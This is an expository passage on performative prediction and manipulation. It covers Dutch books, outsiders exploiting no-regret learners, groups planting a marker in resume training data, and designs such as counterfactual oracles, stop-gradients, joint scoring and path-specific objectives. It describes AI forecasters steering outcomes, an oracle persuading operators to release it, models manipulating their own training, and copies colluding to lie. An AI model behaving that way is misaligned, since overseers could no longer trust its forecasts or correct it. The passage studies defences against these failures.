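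In a second version, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer predicts its Tuesday choice as it would any other future event, and expects to buy a box and lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

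### Ways out for the buyer

The argument assumes that the seller predicts better than chance, and that the buyer can't choose at random in a way the seller can't foresee. It also assumes that the buyer judges each box by the beliefs it held before it started to decide.

A buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict gains money on average instead of losing it. The seller always fills at least one box, so a buyer who picks a box by coin toss finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. As in Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is then to choose each box with equal probability.

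But ordinary causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin, so a buyer that breaks ties alphabetically can still lose. If the seller can see the buyer toss a coin, she can also empty both boxes whenever the buyer does so. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the causal buyer chooses without it and loses $0.25 as before. And a deterministic program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has read its code.

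In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption about the buyer's beliefs. In the version of causal decision theory he prefers, an option must look best at the moment of choice, when leaning towards a box is already evidence that the box is empty. Neither buying a box nor declining passes this test, so the buyer should stay undecided. The buyer makes a profit if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, but if she can, no option is stable. Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying in that case, but he doesn't derive this from the theory. The example is therefore a stronger objection to ignoring what one's own leanings reveal than to causal reasoning in general.

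Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss another repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. Each box is probably empty under at least one of these distributions, so the buyer declines. This buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidential decision theorist declines without any repair, because buying a box is evidence that it is empty. But in 2015 Conitzer constructed a Dutch book against some evidential decision theorists.

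### Steering a learner through its past results

A buyer that kept records would find that it loses an average of 25 cents per box, and could stop buying. But an outsider who knows how a learner uses its records can exploit those records too.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study an outsider who plays the same game many times against a no-regret learner. They compare the outsider's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly random, and letting the learner respond as well as it can. Under mild assumptions, the outsider can earn at least about this much against any no-regret learner. Any earnings above that come from the way the learner learns.

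Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's. Deng and colleagues show that an outsider can beat its Stackelberg value against any such learner in some games. In a version of their example, the outsider plays Up or Down and the learner plays Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the outsider's payoff first:

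| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The outsider would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but a learner that predicts Down will play Middle. The learner plays Right only if it predicts that the outsider will play Up at least half the time. In that case the outsider earns 0 or less on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

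Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds. The learner starts with Left and then always picks the action with the highest total so far. (Real mean-based algorithms switch more gradually, but the result is similar.) The outsider plays Up 500 times and then Down 500 times. These are the totals each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
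| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The outsider earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, an average of 0.9 per round. The learner earns 50 while the outsider plays Up, loses it in the next 50 rounds, and ends with 0. No fixed action would have earned more, so the learner has zero regret.

If declining to play also yields 0, the learner is no worse off than if it had declined. But it could have done much better by committing to play Middle 99 percent of the time and Right 1 percent. The outsider's best response would then have been Down, so the learner would have earned 0.99 per round and the outsider would have lost 1.96. To find that policy, however, the learner would need to know the outsider's payoffs.

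### Swap regret

The learner's mistake shows up if we look separately at the rounds in which it played Right. The outsider played Down in all of them, so Middle would have earned 1 more each time. Swap regret measures how much a learner could have gained by replacing each action, wherever it used that action, with the best substitute:

SwapRegret(T) = maximum over φ of Σ [u(φ(aₜ), cₜ) − u(aₜ, cₜ)]

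Here aₜ and cₜ are the actions of the learner and the outsider in round t, u is the learner's payoff, and φ is a rule that gives a replacement for each of the learner's actions. Ordinary regret is limited to rules that replace every action with the same action. In the example, ordinary regret is 0 and swap regret is 450.

A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret per round goes to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that an outsider can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round against such a learner in the long run. When swap regret is low, each action the learner plays is nearly the best response to the outsider's average play in the rounds where the learner chose that action. The outsider could have committed to that average play from the start, so it can't have earned much more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds.

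Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains how this protects the learner. A no-swap-regret learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches to Right after round 550, it starts a new record, and every entry shows that Middle would have done better. So it soon switches to Middle, and the outsider starts losing 2 per round. A standard method converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

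The protection can be slow to take effect. In another of Hartline's games, the learner gives up at most 0.01 per round by choosing the action that the outsider prefers. While the learner's average regret is still 0.005, the outsider can earn 0.5 per round, even though its Stackelberg value is 0. In games with private information or several stages, a learner needs more than low swap regret to be safe from manipulation.

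### Why a stable mixture doesn't protect a learner

An outsider may also be able to exploit the stable mixtures that Farina and Perdomo obtain from no-regret algorithms.

Suppose the outsider in the same game sees which action the learner has drawn, and plays Up against Left and Down against Right. A learner that draws Left and Right equally often earns 0.05 per round. Against the same sequence of outsider actions, always choosing Left would have earned −0.45, and always choosing Middle or Right would have earned 0. The mixture is therefore stable, yet the outsider earns an average of 1 per round, well above its Stackelberg value of 0. The learner could do better by replacing Right with Middle, but stability requires only that no fixed action would have earned more.

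An algorithm with no swap regret would avoid this mixture. Such an algorithm is practical for a learner with three actions, but a neural network can't keep a separate record for every possible setting of its weights.

### When steering is limited or difficult

Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to keep the outsider to its Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions. The same is true if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, although the outsider can still make a small gain. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, give the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that has worked best in past penalty kicks. A kicker who knows this rule can vary her kicks to take advantage of his adjustments. Her extra payoff can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of kicks, so a hundred times as many kicks would give her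 about ten times the extra payoff, and her advantage per kick would shrink towards zero. Random errors in the goalkeeper's information don't generally protect him.

Finding the best way to steer a learner can be very hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. But an outsider can profit without finding the best plan, for example by playing Up 500 times and then Down 500 times, which requires no computation.

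An outsider may also face several learners at once, such as a marketplace owner whose sellers all use pricing algorithms. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls the sellers' algorithms jointly non-manipulable if the owner, whatever its goals, gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy over time instead of repeating a fixed one. A single no-regret learner has this property exactly when it has no swap regret. With several learners, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group even if none has swap regret.

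The sellers could avoid this by sharing secret random numbers, which would let them act as a single player. But competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness, if they all follow the scheme. These algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves that in general no method can avoid solving a problem that hard.

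### Groups that steer a platform's model

Sellers and workers can also do the steering. A freelancer who edits one resume barely changes a model trained on 25,000 of them, but a coordinated group can have a large effect. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study groups whose members change their own data according to a shared plan. If a share α of the population takes part, the firm trains its model on

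P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is the distribution of the original data and P* is the distribution of the members' altered data.

Suppose the members want the model to associate a harmless mark, such as an unusual symbol in a resume, with the label "database administrator". Each member adds the mark and changes their own label to match. Later, the plan works for anyone whose resume gets that label once it carries the mark. If the firm uses the most accurate possible classifier for its training data, the share of people for whom the plan works is at least

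1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of the original population whose data already contain the mark. Δ is the largest amount by which any other label's probability exceeds the target label's in those data, and is at most 1.

The proof compares two groups' influence on each marked resume. The members contribute α times the resume's frequency in P*, all with the target label. In the original data, another label leads the target label by at most (1 − α)Δ times the resume's frequency in P₀. The plan fails only where this lead is at least as large as the members' contribution. Summed over all marked resumes, failures make up at most (1 − α)Δξ/α of the total.

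To succeed at least 90 percent of the time, even with Δ = 1, the group's members need to outnumber the people who already have the mark by about ten to one. If one resume in 1,000 already has the mark, a group of 1 percent of the population is enough. If only one in 10,000 has it, the group can be as small as 0.1 percent.

A group can also try to make a model ignore a feature. For example, video creators might want a platform to ignore the length of their videos. This may take many more people, because the members have to cancel out real information in the data. If knowing the length shifts the label probabilities by one percentage point on average, the theorem guarantees 90 percent success only if the group makes up at least about 17 percent of the population.

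### The resume experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the first kind of plan on 29,783 resumes from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag resumes with up to ten IT skills. The mark was a rarely used dash, inserted every 20 words.

When members changed both their text and their skill label, the plan worked reliably with less than 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 resumes. People can't always change their labels, so the researchers also tested a plan in which only people who already had the target skill added the dash. For the three skills tested, about 10 percent of those people had to take part, or between 1 and 5 percent of everyone in the data. The model then consistently included the target skill among its predictions for resumes with the dash, but it didn't reliably rank that skill first.

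Training the model for longer made it easier to steer. A model that fits its data closely will also pick up a pattern planted by only a hundred people, so accuracy and resistance to exploitation can conflict. A real platform could, however, remove a planted pattern such as an odd dash once its engineers noticed it.

Organising a group may be harder than influencing the model. Suppose that taking part costs c, that a group of size α gives its members a benefit S(α), and that non-members still get a share γ of it. Joining is worthwhile only if

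S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If the cost of joining is 0.1 and non-members get 80 percent of the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join until the benefit passes 0.5, after which everyone does. Someone may therefore have to pay the first members to join.

### Newer work and self-defence

Later studies have extended collective action to other platforms and to several groups acting at once. In an experiment reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), adding a single song to randomly chosen playlists in the training data made an industry-scale model recommend that song more often. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members can pool their data to estimate beforehand how well a plan will work, and its results suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) analyses several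 groups that try to steer the same model, and finds that success depends on their sizes and how closely their aims agree. Users can also withhold their data altogether, in what *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) calls a data strike and describes as a form of "data leverage".

The technique of planting a mark is much like data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts examples to corrupt a model. But Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", because the members pursue legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. Gig workers often have little say over the algorithms that control their work, and coordinating their data may be one of the few ways they can resist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to strategies for raising drivers' pay on ride-hailing platforms and for getting underrepresented musicians heard.

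Whether such steering counts as self-defence depends partly on whom it harms. Higher fares for drivers may reduce the platform's profits or raise what passengers pay. If a dash gets an unqualified freelancer listed as a database administrator, the platform may lose little, but the client gets poor work and a qualified freelancer loses the job.

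## Designs that remove the reason to steer the outcome

The newspaper's AI had a reason to announce a bank run because readers acted on its forecasts, its score rewarded predictable outcomes, and it could announce whichever forecast scored best. Researchers have proposed designs that remove each of these conditions.

The crudest way to reduce a forecaster's influence is to restrict its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In one design, the oracle must choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This may stop it from persuading its operators to release it, but a short answer can still change the outcome. If the newspaper's AI could answer only "0 percent" or "100 percent", it would still score better by announcing the run.

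### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the influence from every case that counts towards the score:

1. The oracle answers a question.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

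Let E be the event that the answer stays hidden, and F the quantity the oracle predicts. The best answer is the expected value of F given E. Since nobody reads the answer when E happens, the answer can't change this value. The oracle also gains nothing by manipulating the people who do read its answers, because those answers always score zero. This assumes that nobody can tamper with the automatic scoring.

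The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30 percent when the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle announces 30 percent, and the readers' reaction lowers the true probability to 24.6 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were public.

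Heitzig objects that reading the answer puts the reader outside the world it describes. This matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A forecast of how many patients will die if nobody acts is useful because doctors can then act.

The people who ask a question can't use a hidden answer, so operators will want few of them, but the oracle learns only from them. If the system hides one answer in 1,000, 5,000 training examples require five million questions. The hidden cases must also resemble the rest in every way except that nobody reads the answer. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors still test the treatment when they get no answer. And if people respond to a missing answer by asking a second oracle, the first may predict what happens after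 they read the second one's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. Every real user still gets an answer, but the forecasts depend on a model of a situation that never occurs, which makes them harder to check.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Stop-gradient training adjusts a forecast as if it had not affected the outcome. The forecast still has that effect, but the learner is no longer rewarded for using it. Training can settle only on an accurate forecast, which may still be harmful. For example, if the newspaper's AI first learned from records of a banking crisis, its forecast might start above 60 percent and so settle on a 90 percent chance of a run.

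Because this training moves the forecast in small steps, it can avoid the cycles of full retraining. In the traffic example, each extra minute of forecast shortened the trip by a minute, so retraining alternated between 30 and 20 minutes. A forecaster that moves only a tenth of the way towards each outcome goes from 30 to 29, then 28.2, and eventually settles at 25, where the forecast is correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that the equilibrium forecast of a prediction market is also close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it.

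*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single forecasts to the whole training process. Its predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no part of training may reward it for the effects of its announcements. This rule also covers choosing which saved version to keep, so developers can't try many versions and keep the one whose forecasts score best. One way to meet the requirement is to split the training loss into two parts. The first fits explanations to past data. The second extends those explanations to future events, with a stop-gradient so that errors about the future can't alter the explanations.

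The predictor can still forecast what would happen if its operators announced a given number. A separate program uses these forecasts to look for a number q such that

q = predicted probability of the event if the program announces q

If several forecasts qualify, the program chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit. If none qualifies, it can announce a number that comes close. For the newspaper, a rule that prefers the least harmful forecast would select 10 percent. People can therefore still steer the outcome, but they have to state their reasons, and the design is only as good as their definition of harm.

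### Setting forecasters against each other

Suppose a hospital gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. The forecast that scores best is exactly 70 percent, the closest the forecaster can get to 90 without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

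Asking for separate forecasts with and without the care doesn't solve this. As with the central bank's loan, the forecaster can claim that the risk with the care is 95 percent, so that the hospital withholds the care and never tests the claim.

Rubi Hudson's solution, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is to add a second forecaster and reward each one by its own score minus the other's. If q is the true risk under the action the hospital takes, and p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for that action, the first forecaster's expected reward is

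2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)²

The randomness of the outcome lowers both scores equally, so it cancels. Neither forecaster gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable action.

The two forecasters could still tell the same lie and each get a reward of zero. To prevent this, the hospital judges each action by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both forecasters claim that the care leaves a 95 percent risk, either can report the true 20 percent instead. The hospital then provides the care, the honest forecaster gains 2 × 0.75² = 1.125, and the other loses the same amount. If one forecaster makes an action look better than it is, and the hospital takes that action, the other gains by reporting the true risk. So in every equilibrium the hospital takes the best action and both forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this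 without treating some outcomes differently from others, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. They can also still be somewhat dishonest about actions the hospital doesn't take. The hospital can correct this by sometimes choosing at random, only among the actions it considers acceptable. The actions also need detailed descriptions, because a forecaster that helps someone choose a restaurant, for example, might still influence which dish they order. Listing every possible reaction of a newspaper's readers would be even harder, so the method suits a hospital better than a newspaper.

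Hudson tested zero-sum training on simulated decisions with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Training took account of how each forecast affected the decision, so it directly rewarded steering. A model trained alone became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. But its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept improving.

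In a second experiment, the model had already learned to steer. Training it against a frozen copy of itself worked much like a stop-gradient, since the two methods produce nearly identical updates. Training on two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the steering faster and more completely than the stop-gradient did. The environment was very simple, but the comparison suggests that competition can do more than hide the influence from the learner.

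### Ignoring reward that comes through people

Agents that act directly on the world can also steer people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Users' political beliefs are one example, since few people would want a recommender's designers to decide what those beliefs ought to be.

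Their method starts with a diagram of what causes what, in which the designers mark a variable Z as protected. They then predict how Z would develop if the agent followed some harmless default policy. The agent's objective for an action a is

expected reward if the agent does a, but Z develops as it would under the default

Everything except Z responds to the action as usual. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to control Z, because no causal path now leads from the action through Z to the reward.

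In their small test case, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but it is blocked by a person the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with the new objective judges the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path and earns 1. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes in Z that it had no reason to cause.

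The agent may still change the protected variable, Z, as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service with readers' tastes as Z. The selection process scored recommenders as if those tastes had stayed at their starting point or had followed a default course. Tastes drifted less than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping, by contrast, slowed the drift at first but increased it later. Tastes still drifted under the new scoring because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their tastes, and accurate recommendations did so faster because they repeated the same topics.

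The method is therefore safe only if Z is unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it, which is hard to prove for anything as complicated as a person's beliefs. The designers also need the right causal diagram. They can't learn from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through Z over more than one time step, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

### A range that leaves nothing to choose

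Heitzig's design removes the forecaster's freedom to choose between several honest answers without reducing its influence on the outcome. The forecaster reports a set of probabilities, and a rule written beforehand determines which set.

The rule relies on the Knaster–Tarski theorem. If a function F turns one set of probabilities into another, and adding to the input never removes anything from the output, then by this theorem F has a smallest fixed point, contained in all the others.

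To prove this, call a set C self-contained if F(C) lies inside C. The set of all probabilities is self-contained, so at least one such set exists. Let L be the intersection of all self-contained sets.

1. L lies inside every self-contained set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every such C, F(L) lies inside L.
2. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is self-contained too. L must then lie inside F(L).

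Hence F(L) = L. Every other fixed point is self-contained, so L lies inside it. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the proof doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous.

In Heitzig's proposal, f(C) is the probability of the event after the forecaster announces the set C. If the forecaster gives no answer, the probability is a, the uninformed baseline. Someone who hears "10 to 30 percent" may settle on 20 percent and act on that, so F(C) includes the probabilities that result from C, from every smaller set within it, and from no answer. Enlarging C can only add values to F(C), so the theorem applies. The forecaster must report the smallest set that F leaves unchanged.

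For a yes-or-no question, the designers can require the answer to be an interval. Suppose that a higher single forecast never makes the event less likely, that small changes in the forecast never cause jumps, and that a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the numbers in it. With F now giving the smallest interval that contains all the reactions,

F([l, u]) = [the smaller of a and f(l), the larger of a and f(u)]

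If the baseline risk of a bank run is 30 percent, the calculation starts with 0.3 alone. Announcing 0.3 would make the probability 0.246, so the interval grows to [0.246, 0.3]. Announcing 0.246 would make it 0.195, so the interval grows to [0.195, 0.3], and the next step extends it to [0.155, 0.3]. The lower end moves as a single forecast would if it were repeatedly updated, so it approaches the self-fulfilling value of 0.1, while the upper end stays at the baseline. The newspaper therefore announces "10 to 30 percent".

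### What the range costs

With the same baseline of 30 percent, the designs would lead the newspaper to quite different announcements:

| Design | Announced probability of a run | True probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | 24.6% |
| Stop-gradient, starting below 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Stop-gradient, starting above 60% | 90% | 90% |
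| Smallest fixed interval | 10 to 30% | Between 10% and 24.6% |

If announcing the forecast had no effect, the interval would shrink to a single number. For the lender whose default rate is 0.06 + 0.4p, a baseline of 8 percent would give an interval of 8 to 10 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes. A cautious regulator can use the upper end of a range to decide whether to step in. An insurer that has to set a price needs one number, but whichever number in the range it acts on, the resulting probability will still lie in the range.

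Sometimes the loss is much greater. In Heitzig's startup example, the honest forecasts are 10, 80 and 90 percent and the baseline is 40 percent. He assumes that a vague answer unsettles the founder, which breaks the condition on reactions to ranges. As a result, if the answer doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one consists of a continuous range from 10 to about 26 percent and scattered points up to 40. A variant that must include every honest forecast gives 10 to 90 percent, which is too wide to be of much use.

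The rule also doesn't favor good outcomes. If the baseline risk of a bank run were 70 percent, the newspaper would announce "70 to 90 percent", even though an honest forecast of 10 percent would probably have saved the bank. Bengio and colleagues' program could choose that forecast. The interval seems better when people disagree about which outcome is good, as a founder and her competitors would. But when almost everyone wants the bank to survive, avoiding a choice between outcomes is a poor reason to let it fail.

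### Learners that foresee their own updates

These designs remove incentives that come from the score or reward. A learner that can foresee how training will change its weights might also care about what it will become, and could accept a lower score now to influence that.

A misleading answer lowers a counterfactual oracle's score only if the answer stays hidden. If it would lower the score by 0.5 and the system hides one answer in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.0005. An oracle that optimizes only for the current question has no reason to accept even that loss. One that optimized for influence over which questions people ask next, and so over what it learns next, could gain that influence with very little expected loss. Hiding more answers would increase the loss.

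A stop-gradient prevents the update from rewarding influence, but it can't prevent a learner that already plans ahead from using it. Bengio and colleagues' fixed dataset gives more protection, since nothing the predictor announces can affect its current training run. A later run may still include records of what its announcements caused. They acknowledge that training could produce a predictor with hidden aims of its own, and prove that

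probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure them.

Zero-sum scoring has a different weakness if the forecasters are copies of one model. If each expects the other to give the same answer it does, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, each expects a reward of zero whatever it says. A model that cared about its later weights could then lie without expecting a lower reward.

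Designers could use path-specific objectives to protect the weights themselves. The delivery robot would then plan as if today's route had no effect on tomorrow's habits. This would remove its incentive to manipulate its own training, but it would also prevent the robot from avoiding a bad habit, so it would take the yard route and deliver 10 parcels instead of 16.

Heitzig's rule doesn't let the learner choose the interval, but the interval still depends on the learner's estimates of how people would react to announcements nobody has made. He leaves open how to train those estimates, since only the announcement actually made produces an outcome to check. If the newspaper always publishes a forecast, nobody observes the baseline, and a learner that estimated the baseline at 65 percent instead of 30 would change the answer to "65 to 90 percent". The newspaper could test the baseline by publishing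 nothing on some randomly chosen days, as a counterfactual oracle's operators hide some of its answers.
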